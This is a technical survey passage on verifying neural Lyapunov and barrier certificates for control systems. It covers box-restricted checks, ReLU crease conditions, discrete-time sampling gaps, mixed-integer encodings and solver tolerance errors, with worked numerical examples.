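If a checker proves the barrier conditions only on a box, a trajectory that starts in the box with B ≥ 0 keeps B ≥ 0 as long as it stays there, so it reaches no unsafe state before it first leaves. The proof guarantees nothing after that, even if the trajectory returns, because it may return with B < 0.

In the logic that Tan and Platzer use, a differential equation can include a domain constraint, and a safety formula then covers a trajectory only until it first violates the constraint. This limit is explicit in the formula, but not in a solver's unsat answer.

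Even a constant function can pass the conditions. Take x' = 1, with initial states -0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, unsafe states x ≥ 2 and the box [-1, 1]. The function B = 1 is non-negative on the initial states, the box contains no unsafe states, and B is never zero. All three counterexample queries are therefore unsat, yet every trajectory from an initial state reaches x = 2 within 2.5 units of time. The checker never tested whether B is negative at the unsafe states, because they lie outside the box.

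Li and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a box that contains the whole set B ≥ 0. For a fixed controller, every x in the box must then satisfy

∇B(x) · f(x) ≥ -αB(x), or B(x) < 0.

If a check on a box proves that a neural B is negative on the box's boundary, a trajectory that starts inside with B ≥ 0 cannot reach the boundary, for the same reason as in the Lyapunov case. It therefore stays in the box forever and cannot reach an unsafe state outside. The check cannot prove what B does outside the box, but this argument holds whatever values B takes there.

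In the rotation example, B = 2 - x1^2 - x2^2 is at most -0.25 on the boundary of [-1.5, 1.5]^2. This box contains only small parts of the unsafe set, near the corners of the box, but the check proves that trajectories from the initial set reach no unsafe state anywhere in the plane. On [-1, 1]^2 the three barrier queries are also unsat, but B is positive on most of the boundary, so trajectories may leave the box. If the set B ≥ 0 has to reach the boundary, the user can require that the vector field not point outwards there, as with V.

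### Claims about the whole state space

Global stability means that the origin is stable and every trajectory converges to it, from any starting state. No finite collection of boxes covers all states, and larger boxes do not help by themselves, even if V decreases everywhere. Consider

x1' = -6x1/(1 + x1^2)^2 + 2x2,
x2' = -2(x1 + x2)/(1 + x1^2)^2,

with V = x1^2/(1 + x1^2) + x2^2. V is positive and its Lie derivative is negative at every non-zero state, so these inequalities hold on every box. But the trajectory that starts at (10, 1) moves to the right at a speed of about 2 forever. The first term of V never exceeds 1, so V can fall while x1 grows without limit.

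The containment condition prevents this mistake. On a square with half-width L, V at the boundary state (L, 0) is L^2/(1 + L^2), which is below 1. Containment therefore certifies only levels below 1, however large the square is, so it excludes the state (10, 1), where V is about 1.99.

A global proof must therefore also show that V confines trajectories. Tan and Platzer prove a rule for global asymptotic stability that requires the usual conditions at every non-zero state. It also requires that, for each number b, all states with V(x) ≤ b lie within some finite distance of the origin. The example fails this last requirement for b = 1, because V is below 1 on the whole x1-axis. A network with bounded output, such as a weighted sum of tanh neurons, also fails it, because every state satisfies V(x) ≤ b when b is above the network's upper bound.

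Requirements like this are easy to overlook. A remark in Hassan Khalil's textbook on nonlinear systems suggests a rule for the stability of sets. Tan and Platzer also show that this rule is unsound because it does not require the set to be bounded.

With polynomials, an exact solver can handle the inequalities over all real numbers. For the linear pendulum θ' = ω, ω' = -θ - ω, Tan and Platzer use

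V = θ^2/2 + ((θ + ω)^2 + ω^2)/4.

V lies between (θ^2 + ω^2)/4 and θ^2 + ω^2, and its Lie derivative is at most -V/2, which proves that every trajectory of the linear model converges exponentially to the origin. The proof doesn't extend to a real pendulum, because the model replaces sin θ with θ, which is accurate only for small angles. For example, a real pendulum can rest upright, so not all of its trajectories converge to the origin.

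Proving a global claim about a nonlinear system requires reducing an infinitely large region to something a checker can handle. In the inverted pendulum that Liu and colleagues proved globally stable, the inequality on 2‖P Dg‖ depends on the state only through cos(x1). The cosine repeats every 2π, so a check for x1 between -π and π covers every state. The quadratic function x^T P x keeps each trajectory in a bounded region because it grows without limit in every direction.

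Another reduction works when a neural controller has bounded output. Suppose x' = -x + u(x), where the network u's outputs stay in [-0.5, 0.5]. For |x| ≥ 1, the Lie derivative of x^2 is at most -2x^2 + |x|, which is at most -x^2. Every trajectory therefore enters [-1, 1] and stays there, whatever the network's weights are, so a box check only has to cover [-1, 1].

Scaling can also reduce a check of the whole space to a check of a bounded set. In the rotation example, doubling x doubles f(x) and multiplies the Lie derivative by four, so the derivative's sign on the unit circle determines its sign everywhere. The same holds for a linear system and a ReLU network without biases, except that the Lie derivative only doubles. Biases or nonlinear dynamics usually break this scaling. The remaining option is to prove the inequality for all real numbers, without restricting x to a box, for example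 in Lean.

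## ReLU certificates in continuous and discrete time

The Lie derivative exists only where the candidate has a gradient. On activation region i, a ReLU network is the affine function B(x) = w_i · x + b_i, with gradient w_i. At the boundary between two regions, at least one neuron's input is zero. The network is continuous there, but its gradient usually jumps, which leaves the Lie derivative undefined.

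Creases have no volume, so a random sample almost never lands on one. A proof still has to cover them, because trajectories cross them and can travel along them.

### Rates of change at a crease

The directional derivative of B at x in the direction v is

B'(x; v) = the limit of (B(x + hv) - B(x))/h as h shrinks to zero from above.

The directional derivative B'(x; v) exists everywhere for a ReLU network. A short enough step from x in the direction v stays in one of the adjoining regions, and B'(x; v) equals w_i · v for that region. If the step runs along a crease, the regions on both sides give the same value. With v = f(x), the directional derivative is the rate at which B changes just after a trajectory passes through x. A continuous function whose rate in this sense is never positive cannot increase, so Lyapunov's argument still works with V'(x; f(x)) in place of the Lie derivative.

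For a ReLU network, Clarke's generalised gradient at x is the set containing every w_i from the full-dimensional regions that touch x, and all weighted averages of them. A weighted average multiplied by f(x) lies between the smallest and the largest w_i · f(x), so to check the whole set it is enough to check each adjoining piece. The true rate is one of the products w_i · f(x), so if they all have the required sign, the true rate does too.

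In the cubic example, both pieces of |x| decrease up to |x| = 0.9, as shown earlier. At the origin, where the slope changes from -1 to 1, the generalised gradient is the interval [-1, 1], but f(0) = 0, so the product of f(0) and any element of the interval is zero. Creases away from the equilibrium are no harder to check. V = |x| + ReLU(x - 0.5) has slopes 1 and 2 at x = 0.5, where x' = -0.375. The two pieces give rates of -0.375 and -0.75, and the true rate is -0.375 because the trajectory moves left, where the slope is 1.

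In two dimensions, the candidate B = 1 - |x1| - |x2| is non-negative on a diamond. At the top corner, (0, 1), the gradient of B is (-1, -1) to the right of the crease and (1, -1) to the left. If x' = -x, the velocity at the corner is (0, -1), and B increases at a rate of 1 under both gradients, so the corner passes the check. In the rotation example, the velocity there is (1, -0.1). The left gradient gives a rate of 1.1, but the trajectory moves right, where the rate is -0.9, so it leaves the diamond.

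Some checkers avoid the problem by assigning ReLU a derivative of 0 or 1 at its kink. Here either choice gives the gradient (0, -1) and a rate of +0.1, which has the wrong sign. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2026), by Ren, Xue and colleagues, criticises earlier work for assuming such a derivative.

For a fixed, continuous vector field, creases add little work because the value of w_i · f(x) on the edge of region i is the limit of its values inside the region. In the rotation example, the rate is -0.7 at (0.1, 0.9), a point near the corner and inside the right-hand piece, so the failure also occurs where the gradient exists. A checker can prove that V never rises by proving w_i · f(x) ≤ 0 on every full-dimensional region, edges included, and every V that never rises passes this check.

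### When the input can differ from piece to piece

Creases matter more when the controller is not fixed in advance. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, use the same diamond with the system

x1' = x1 + u,
x2' = -x1 + 5x2,

where the input u can be any real number. At the top corner, the right-hand piece requires u ≤ -5 and the left-hand piece requires u ≥ 5. Wherever the gradient exists, some input keeps B from falling. At the corner no input does, because x2' is 5 whatever u is. A controller that used -5 on the right and 5 on the left would push the state onto the crease from both sides, and the state would then slide up the crease and out of the diamond.

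Zhang and colleagues give an exact condition that covers such states. The set B ≥ 0 is forward invariant under a controller if and only if every state x on its boundary has an adjoining region i such that

- the velocity does not point out of region i,
- w_i · x' ≥ 0.

For the first requirement, the checker tests each neuron whose input is zero at x. That input must not fall if the neuron is on in region i, and must not rise if it is off. Together, the two requirements mean that B'(x; x') ≥ 0.

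The proof relies on Nagumo's theorem. If B(x) = 0 and v is small, a ReLU network satisfies B(x + v) = B'(x; v) exactly, so near x the safe set has the shape of the cone of directions in which B does not decrease. Nagumo's theorem requires the velocity to lie in that cone. The earlier failure with B = x^3 cannot recur, because a piecewise affine function cannot flatten out gradually as it approaches zero. The theorem assumes that the closed loop has unique solutions, so the controller's output may not jump arbitrarily between neighbouring states.

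### Finding the regions on the boundary

The condition only concerns regions that meet the surface B = 0, and most of the work lies in finding them. The 2023 algorithm has three stages:

1. Divide the state space into small boxes, bound B on each, and keep the boxes where B might be zero.
2. In each remaining box, use interval arithmetic to find the neurons that might switch. List their on-off combinations, and use a linear program to discard those with no state where B = 0. Then find which of the remaining regions meet one another on the surface.
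3. Solve an optimisation problem for every region and for every intersection of regions, looking for a violation.

The inside of a region passes the last stage automatically if the input is unlimited and enters the dynamics through a constant matrix G for which w_i^T G is non-zero, because a large enough input can then produce any rate. At an intersection, one input that works for all the pieces that meet there is enough.

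On a two-variable polynomial system, Zhang and colleagues checked a network with one layer of 1,024 neurons in 108 seconds. The first two stages took all but 0.8 seconds of that time. dReal took 1.3 seconds to check a network with 32 neurons and had not finished checking one with 64 after three hours. For a spacecraft with six state variables, the largest network had 207,405 regions on the boundary, and the check took almost four hours.

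A year later, *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the boxes with a search that moves along the surface. The search starts in a region where the line between an initial state and an unsafe state crosses the surface, which it must do because B changes sign along it. From each region it finds, the search switches one neuron at a time and uses linear programs to test whether the neighbouring region also meets the surface. When it finds no new neighbours, it has listed every region on that connected part of the surface. It then tries quick tests that are sufficient for safety, and solves the full problem only where they fail.

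The search saves a lot of time when few regions touch the surface. One network with two layers of 512 neurons had only 15 such regions, and SEEV took 3.3 seconds while the 2023 algorithm took 631 seconds. For a system with eight state variables and a network with four layers of 16 neurons, SEEV took 22 seconds. The older algorithm, which must divide the eight-dimensional space into boxes, ran for more than three hours.

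SEEV also trains networks to have fewer regions on the boundary. Its training penalty grows when samples near B = 0 have different on-off patterns. SEEV replaces the on-off switch with a steep sigmoid so that training can follow a gradient, and it clusters the samples to avoid forcing one pattern on the whole surface. For a spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons, the penalty cut the number of boundary regions from more than 6,000 to 627 without shrinking the certified set. In one aircraft network, the number fell from 40 to 13, but the certified set lost about 6% of its coverage.

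### Checking fewer regions, and refuting candidates

Both algorithms still have difficulty with intersections, because n regions that meet at a state can form up to 2^n - 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten regions. Ren and colleagues avoid these combinations by using a different description of the directions that lead into a set.

The 2023 proof relies on the Bouligand tangent cone, which contains the directions that lead from x into the set or along its boundary. The Clarke tangent cone is smaller, because its directions must also do so from every nearby state in the set. For example, the ReLU network B = x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2) equals max(x1, x2), so the unsafe states are those with both coordinates negative. From the origin, the velocity (1, -1) leads into the safe set, so it lies in the Bouligand cone. From the nearby state (-0.1, 0), the same velocity leads into the unsafe set, so it is not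 in the Clarke cone at the origin.

For a fixed vector field that is locally Lipschitz, a theorem from Clarke and co-authors' textbook shows that it makes no difference which cone the check uses, provided that the check covers every boundary state. The Clarke cone gives a simpler condition for ReLU networks:

w_i · f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in region i with B(x) = 0, edges included.

This must hold in each "valid" region, which is a full-dimensional region where the surface B = 0 either passes through the interior or covers a whole face. Each corner therefore needs at most one check per region that meets there. The theorem assumes that B is positive inside the safe set and zero only on its boundary.

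Another example with a crease shows why the restriction to valid regions matters. Let B = x2 + ReLU(x2 - |x1|), with constant velocity (1, 0.1). The set B ≥ 0 is the half-plane x2 ≥ 0, and the velocity points into it. One of the regions above the crease has gradient (-1, 2), which gives a rate of -0.8, but that region touches the surface B = 0 only at the origin. A checker that applied the rate condition to every adjoining piece would reject this correct barrier.

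To list the valid regions, the algorithm repeatedly halves a line segment between an initial state and an unsafe state, keeping the piece where B changes sign, until that piece is very short. It tests the regions there and then moves outwards through every face that the surface B = 0 crosses. It finds all the valid regions if this surface is connected. The other two barrier conditions also need to be checked only on the surface. For example, if the initial set is connected, does not meet the surface, and contains one state with B > 0, then B is positive on the whole set.

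In each valid region, an optimiser first searches for a state where w_i · f(x) is negative. Any such state, even one on an edge, shows that the set is not invariant. If the optimiser finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists. If dReal returns unsat in every region, the set is invariant.

The 2023 method could not refute invariance in this way. It has one condition for the inside of a region and a more lenient one for the edges. Standard optimisers do not accept the strict inequalities that describe the inside, so the program searches the edges as well, and a failure found on an edge may not be a real violation. The method could already show that a candidate's safe set overlapped the unsafe states, as it did for two networks whose training had stopped early. Its proofs of invariance depend on the optimiser finding the global minimum, which is hard to guarantee for nonlinear dynamics.

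Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on four systems and reached a verdict on all of them. The 2023 method verified five, all on a two-variable system, and returned "unknown" or ran out of memory on the rest. Where both methods finished, the new one was faster in all but one case. For example, it took 3.9 seconds on a 32-neuron network in two dimensions, while the 2023 method took 24. The new method still took 8.6 hours on a network with two layers of 12 neurons and six state variables. The comparison did not include SEEV, and the new condition applies to an easier problem, in which the controller is given.

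### Discrete time

Creases cause no difficulty in discrete time, because the conditions use only the network's values. If g(x) is the next state, the Lyapunov condition becomes V(g(x)) - V(x) < 0, and the barrier condition becomes B(g(x)) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0. The barrier condition has to hold on the whole safe set because even a state far from the surface B = 0 can cross it in one step.

In discrete time, the difficulty is in the formula, where V appears twice, once at x and once at g(x), and g may also contain a neural controller. If V has k ReLU neurons, each of the two states has up to 2^k on-off patterns, giving up to 4^k combinations. Li and colleagues describe how a verifier can treat the whole expression as a single function. The bounds on that function must be tight when the time step is short, because V(g(x)) and V(x) then nearly cancel. In the rotation example with a step of 0.01,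 V falls by only 0.2% per step. As explained earlier, the next state must also stay in the checked region.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine safety and convergence in one discrete-time certificate. Their test case is a spacecraft whose neural controller learned by trial and error. It must reach a set of goal states without entering an unsafe one. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, the certificate V must satisfy

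- V(x) ≤ β at every initial state,
- V(x) - V(g(x)) ≥ ε at every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β,
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.

From an initial state, V falls by at least ε at each step until the state reaches the goal. Until then, V stays at or below β, so the state is never unsafe. On a bounded region V has a minimum, which limits the number of steps to (β - min V)/ε. This certificate avoids the numerical trouble at the equilibrium because it requires V to decrease only outside the goal, and by a fixed margin. However, it proves only that the state reaches the goal, not what happens afterwards.

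Mandal and colleagues check the conditions with neural network verifiers, programs that prove a relation between a network's inputs and outputs or return a counterexample. Checking the certificate involves only one time step, whereas following the controller directly through many steps would require a copy of its network for each. Mandal and colleagues also simplify the task by "filtering", which uses a small wrapper around the network to return a fixed low value on the goal states and a fixed high value on the unsafe states. The third condition then holds automatically. Filtering also makes training easier, because without it an untrained network may output a large value on the goal, making a state about to arrive there look like a violation.

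### What happens between samples

A discrete-time proof covers only the sampled moments. In the rotation example, trajectories circle the origin once every 2π units of time. Sampling at that interval hides the rotation, because each step just multiplies the state by e^(-0.2π), or about 0.53.

Let the initial states be the disc of radius 0.1 around (1, 0), and the unsafe states the disc of radius 0.1 around (-0.73, 0). The candidate B = x1 is positive on the initial disc and negative on the unsafe one. If x1 ≥ 0, then 0.53x1 ≥ 0, so the discrete barrier condition also holds. But the trajectory from (1, 0) reaches (-0.73, 0), the center of the unsafe disc, after half a turn. A continuous-time check would reject B, because x1' = x2 is negative on the lower half of the line x1 = 0.

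A bound on how far B can change between samples closes this gap. Suppose that B changes by at most L per unit of distance, that the state moves no faster than M, and that samples are h apart. Every moment is within h/2 of a sample, so B is never more than LMh/2 below its value at the nearest one. If the discrete check proves

B(x) ≥ LMh/2

at every sample, B is non-negative at all times. For a ReLU network, L can be the length of the longest w_i. The speed limit M must hold wherever the trajectory can go between samples, including states outside the set that the discrete check covered.

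For B = x1 on the unit disc, L is 1 and M is about 1, so sampling every 2π requires a margin of about 3.2. B never exceeds 1 there, so the false certificate fails. With the earlier barrier B = 2 - x1^2 - x2^2, samples that start in the unit disc stay in it, where B is at least 1. On the larger disc where B ≥ 0, L is about 2.83 and M is about 1.42, so the proof also holds in continuous time for any sampling interval up to 0.49. A tighter method, which needs more computation, encloses every state that the system can reach during one interval and checks that the enclosure contains no unsafe state.

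Convergence carries over from the samples to the whole trajectory more easily than safety does. If |f(x)| ≤ K|x| near the origin, the distance to the origin grows by a factor of at most e^(Kh) between samples, so if the samples converge to zero, the whole trajectory does too. For the rotation example sampled every 2π, this factor is about 550, which is too large to be useful for safety, but any finite factor is enough for convergence.

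These arguments assume that g gives the true state at the next sample. Many discrete-time models instead use an approximation such as x + h f(x). In the rotation example with h = 0.5, this approximation increases the distance from the origin by 7% per step, while the true distance falls by 5%. When g is an approximation, the margin must also include a bound on its error.

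## Encoding ReLU certificates as mixed-integer programs

The methods for ReLU barriers described above list activation regions and check them one at a time. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) has a linear objective and linear constraints, and some of its variables must be integers. Encoding the check as a MILP makes each neuron's on-off status one of these integer variables. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX can then often rule out large groups of on-off combinations at once.

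### One binary variable per neuron

Suppose a neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and let y = ReLU(x). A binary variable z, which is 0 or 1, selects one of the two pieces of the ReLU:

y ≥ 0,
y ≥ x,
y ≤ uz,
y ≤ x - l(1 - z).

If z = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ x. Together with y ≥ x, this gives y = x, so x is non-negative because y ≥ 0. If z = 0, the third constraint gives y = 0, so x is at most zero because y ≥ x. In each case the remaining upper bound on y holds automatically, because x lies between l and u. The encoding is therefore exact. It is called the big-M encoding because many programs use one large number M for both u and -l.

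In the cubic example, the candidate |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) on [-1, 1] needs only one binary variable, since one neuron is on when the other is off. With l = -1 and u = 1, the outputs y1 and y2 are non-negative and satisfy

y1 ≥ x, y1 ≤ z, y1 ≤ x + 1 - z,
y2 ≥ -x, y2 ≤ 1 - z, y2 ≤ -x + z.

At x = 0.6, z = 0 is impossible because y1 would have to be both at least 0.6 and at most 0. With z = 1, y1 is 0.6 and y2 is 0, so V = 0.6.

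The limits l and u must be correct, because a wrong limit removes states from the search. If the user sets u = 0.5 in this example, no values of y1 and z satisfy the constraints at x = 0.6, so the solver never checks that state. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) warn in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* that choosing an arbitrary large M is unsound for this reason. Since V can be scaled up freely, no fixed M is large enough for every network.

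### Maximising the violation

Published MILP checks mostly concern discrete time, where the conditions use only the values of V. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, ask the solver for the largest value on a box of

V(g(x)) - V(x) + κV(x),

where g(x) is the next state and κ > 0 is the required rate. The program contains two copies of V, along with the controller and a model of the dynamics. At the equilibrium the expression is zero. If its maximum is also zero, V(g(x)) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) throughout the box. If the maximum is positive, the solver returns the state with the largest violation, and it usually finds other counterexamples on the way, which are useful for training.

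The solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation is an ordinary linear program, which is quick to solve, and its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum. If the bound is too high to prove the condition, the solver picks a binary variable and tries 0 and 1 separately. It drops any branch that has no solutions or a low enough bound. It can stop as soon as the highest bound among the remaining branches is non-positive, since that proves the condition.

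For example, let g(x) = x/2 and V(x) = |x| on [-1, 1]. At x = 0 the relaxation allows V(g(x)) to be as large as 0.5, so the first upper bound on V(g(x)) - V(x) is 0.5. Setting the binary variable for g(x) to 1 forces x ≥ 0 and V(g(x)) = x/2, so the difference is at most -x/2. Setting it to 0 forces x ≤ 0, and the difference is then at most x/2. The maximum is zero in both branches, which proves that V never increases from x to g(x).

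Positivity needs a small change, because these solvers don't accept strict inequalities. Dai and colleagues build V from a network φ as

V(x) = φ(x) - φ(0) + |Rx|_1,

where |·|_1 is the sum of absolute values and R is a matrix that sends only the origin to zero. Without the last term, V would probably be affine near the origin and therefore negative on one side of it. They then check that V(x) ≥ ε|Rx|_1 for some ε between 0 and 1.

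*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) avoids the positivity check. One of its candidates is ReLU(φ(x) - φ(0)) + ε|x|_1, which is positive away from the origin for any weights, so the solver only has to check the decrease condition.

### Why tight limits decide the running time

When z may be a fraction, the two upper limits on y together allow

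y ≤ u(x - l)/(u - l).

At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows up to -ul/(u - l). This is 0.5 for limits of ±1 and 50 for limits of ±100. In a network with many neurons these errors add up, and loose limits may force the solver to fix most of the binary variables before it finds a useful bound. In the worst case, the solver visits all 2^k combinations of k binary variables.

Interval arithmetic gives valid limits on each neuron's input with little computation. The user can get tighter limits by minimising and maximising that input with a linear program or a smaller MILP, as *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) notes. This takes two extra optimisations per neuron.

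Tight limits also remove binary variables, because a neuron with l ≥ 0 is always on and one with u ≤ 0 is always off. Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the region into boxes and compute limits for each neuron on each box, which fixes many neurons as on or off. Wu and colleagues use the largest limit found anywhere in the network as M for every neuron. This is sound, but it makes the relaxation looser than necessary.

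### Replacing nonlinear dynamics

According to *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025), a MILP can exactly represent piecewise-affine systems, ReLU controllers, and controllers that solve a quadratic program at each state. But most physical systems contain sines or products of variables, which the user must replace with piecewise-linear approximations.

Dai and colleagues train a ReLU network to imitate the robot's dynamics and check V against that network. They describe their verification as exact, but it is exact only for the network. For a three-dimensional quadrotor, the network's mean squared error was about 10^-4, and V sometimes rose in simulations of the original equations. The simulated quadrotor still always reached its goal, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

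A proof about the true system needs a bound on the error at every state, not an average. Suppose the true next state is always within e of the model's, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance. The check then gives

V(true next state) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) + Le.

If trajectories stay in the checked region, V eventually falls to about Le/κ, but the inequality does not guarantee that it falls further. With L = 1, κ = 0.01 and an error of e = 0.01, V may stay as high as about 1. A mean squared error of 10^-4 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.01, but the largest error may be much greater. A later section covers the further problems of bounding the error of a model learned from data.

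Wu and colleagues instead compute affine lower and upper bounds on the true dynamics in each cell, and let the next state be anything between them. Every true transition satisfies these bounds, so a proof that uses them also holds for the true system. The bounds also allow transitions that the true system cannot make, so a counterexample may be spurious. When it is, they split the cell and compute tighter bounds.

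In the cubic example, the choice of envelope determines whether the bound proves that x decreases. On [0, 0.9], the slope of f(x) = -x + x^3 is at most 1.43 in absolute value. One rule uses only this fact and gives f(x) ≤ 1.43x, which is too weak to prove that x decreases. Another rule uses the convexity of f on this interval. The graph of a convex function lies on or below the line between its endpoints, so f(x) ≤ -0.19x, which proves that x decreases when x > 0. On the larger cell [-0.9, 0.9], f is not convex, and the best affine upper bound that is exact at x = 0.9 is about 0.18 - 0.39x. This bound is positive at the origin, where f is zero.

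### The step that continuous time adds

In continuous time the program must also contain the gradient. For a network with one hidden layer, V(x) = Σ a_j ReLU(w_j · x + b_j) + c, the Lie derivative is

Σ a_j z_j q_j, where q_j = w_j · f(x).

Each term multiplies a binary variable by a quantity that depends on the state, which a linear program cannot express directly. If q_j lies between known limits m_j and M_j, a new variable p_j can replace the product:

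m_j z_j ≤ p_j ≤ M_j z_j,
q_j - M_j(1 - z_j) ≤ p_j ≤ q_j - m_j(1 - z_j).

These constraints give p_j = q_j when z_j = 1 and p_j = 0 when z_j = 0, so the replacement is exact. In a deeper network, p_j is the rate of change of neuron j's output. Weighted sums of these rates give the rates at the next layer's inputs, so each neuron adds one product. The only approximation left is the envelope for f.

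At a crease, a neuron's input is zero and the constraints allow either value of z. The solver therefore checks every adjoining piece, but it may also check combinations of z values that occur in no activation region and report a false violation.

For V = |x| in the cubic example, splitting the region at the origin removes the binary variables. On [0, 0.9] one neuron is always on and the other always off, so the Lie derivative is f(x), which is at most -0.19x. The maximum of the Lie derivative plus 0.1V is therefore zero, at x = 0. The same holds on [-0.9, 0], so V shrinks at least as fast as e^(-0.1t), and the proof doesn't need to exclude a neighborhood of the equilibrium. This works only because the envelope is exact at the equilibrium. If the envelope allowed an extra error of 0.01, the solver would find apparent violations for |x| up to about 0.05. With the single cell [-0.9, 0.9], it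 would find them for |x| up to about 0.46.

Another approach keeps the dynamics exact but does not use a MILP. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) lists the activation regions in parallel and checks each one separately. Within a region only f is nonlinear, and the method bounds the Lie derivative there by repeated subdivision. Positivity is easier to check, because an affine function on a bounded region takes its minimum at a corner.

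### What the solvers handled in 2021 and 2023

Dai and colleagues trained a controller and V together, using Gurobi to find violations. The table gives the neurons in each hidden layer and the average time for training and checking on small boxes:

| System | State variables | Dynamics | Controller | V | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 8, 4, 4 | 8.4 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 7, 7 | 6, 4 | 10, 10, 4 | 948 s |
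| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 10, 10 | 16, 8 | 16, 12, 8 | 65.7 h |

The first two times are for a method that adds counterexamples to the training set. This method had not finished after five days on the 3D quadrotor, so the time shown there is for a method that adjusts the weights to reduce the largest violation directly. Since V appears twice, the programs contain up to 46, 72 and 116 binary variables for neurons, plus some for absolute values and input limits. Larger boxes took much longer, up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the planar quadrotor. Dai and colleagues say their biggest obstacle is the computation needed to solve these programs.

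Their estimate of the region of attraction can also be invalid, because they choose the level of V from its minimum on the boundary of the box, and a discrete-time state can jump over that boundary. Wu and colleagues instead minimise V over a ring that extends outward from the boundary far enough to contain any state that leaves the box in one step. A state that starts in the box with V below this minimum cannot leave while V decreases.

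Wu and colleagues used CPLEX and envelopes on four systems. They also ran the same training loop with dReal as the checker:

| System | State variables | Box | MILP | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | ±12 | 8.1 s | 6.0 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | ±3 | 9.8 s | 421 s, 60% of runs succeeded |
| Cart and pole | 4 | ±1 | 0.9 h | none succeeded in 2 h |
| Planar drone | 6 | ±1 | 13 h | none succeeded in 24 h |

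The MILP was clearly better on three systems, though it required more work from the user. For the cart and pole, Wu and colleagues split the dynamics into six functions and bounded each separately, whereas dReal accepts the original formula. The paper does not give the sizes of its networks for V, so the times are hard to compare with those of Dai and colleagues.

A fast search for counterexamples was just as important. Wu and colleagues follow the gradient from random states towards larger violations, and call the MILP solver only when this search has finished. When they used the MILP to find every counterexample, the pendulum example took more than 300 seconds.

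Their models of these systems advance in steps of 0.05 seconds. The bounds they use for the next state match the approximation x + 0.05f(x). The proof would have to account for the error in this approximation to apply to the continuous system.

### Wu's theorem on convergence near the origin

The envelope is usually inexact at the equilibrium, so Wu and colleagues leave out a small box in which every coordinate is below ε in size. Outside it they require V > 0 and a fall of more than ζ at each step, for some ζ > 0. They also need V(0) = 0, and a sublevel set V ≤ ρ whose states never jump out of the checked box. For a trajectory that starts in this set, they prove that

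- it reaches the small box after at most V(x)/ζ steps, rounded up, where x is the starting state,
- from then on V stays at or below Cε, provided that Cε < ρ,
- for any distance η, a small enough ε guarantees that the state eventually stays within η of the origin.

The constant C comes from the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the controller. These bound how far a trajectory can jump when it leaves the small box, after which V falls again. The controller's output at the origin must also be within a fixed multiple of ε of the equilibrium input.

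The third guarantee requires the check to pass at each smaller ε. A single pass at ε = 0.1, the value used in all the experiments, proves only that trajectories reach the small excluded box and that V stays below Cε afterwards. For the cart and pole, this box has a volume of 0.0016, about 8% of the volume of the average certified region.

The theorem's constants can also be too large to use. To obtain the invariant set, Wu and colleagues assume that the half-width of the checked box is at least ε times a product of such constants. For the cart and pole, the half-width is 1, but ε times the product is about 8 for the linear controller from which training started. The assumption is probably much stronger than necessary. Under the linearised dynamics with the same controller, a state that starts in the small box is at most about 0.34 from the origin after one step. A further MILP could bound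 this distance directly for the trained controller.

### Mixed-integer checks since then

Ledesma Martin and Pauli build on this method and still use CPLEX, with envelopes from alpha-beta-CROWN. They mainly change the form of V. One candidate is half the squared length of G(x) - G(0), where the network G is built so that distances between its outputs stay between μ and ν times the distances between its inputs. V then lies between μ^2|x|^2/2 and ν^2|x|^2/2, so it is positive away from the origin and grows without limit. The squares turn the check into a mixed-integer quadratic program, which is generally slower to solve. After a successful check, they enlarge the region by verifying one surrounding ring at a time, without retraining. They also exclude a neighbourhood of the origin and note that the result therefore supports practical stability at most.

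Quadratic programs of this kind also work when V is not a neural network. For piecewise-affine systems with ReLU controllers, *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) encodes both the system and the controller exactly and maximises the violation outside a small box. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) computes the largest difference between a network and a slower controller already known to be stable. If the difference is small enough, the network is stable too.

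Li and colleagues, who develop a competing tool, write that mixed-integer methods suit only relatively shallow piecewise-linear networks and make little use of GPUs. The network sizes above are consistent with their claim.

### What solver tolerances do to the claim

Gurobi and CPLEX use floating-point arithmetic. By default, both accept solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10^-6 (the feasibility tolerance) and binary variables that are within 10^-5 of 0 or 1 (the integrality tolerance).

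Large limits magnify the error allowed by the integrality tolerance. If u = 1,000 and z = 0.00001, the constraint y ≤ uz allows an output of 0.01 from a neuron that should be off. The solver may then report a violation that the network does not have. The user can detect this by evaluating the network at the returned state.

Errors in the upper bound are more serious because they can hide a real violation. The solver computes each bound in rounded arithmetic, so it may report -10^-8 when the true maximum is +10^-8. It may also discard a branch that has a solution.

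A mixed-integer solver's tolerances can cause errors in both directions, whereas δ in dReal never makes an unsat answer wrong. No theorem limits the error in the solver's reported bound to 10^-6.

The equilibrium is again the hardest point to check, because the exact maximum there is zero and rounding can make the computed value slightly positive or negative. Dai and colleagues accept a maximum of around 10^-6 as zero. Even if that maximum is correct, it proves only that V(g(x)) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x) + 10^-6. This guarantees only that V falls to about 10^-6/κ, which is 0.001 for κ = 0.001.

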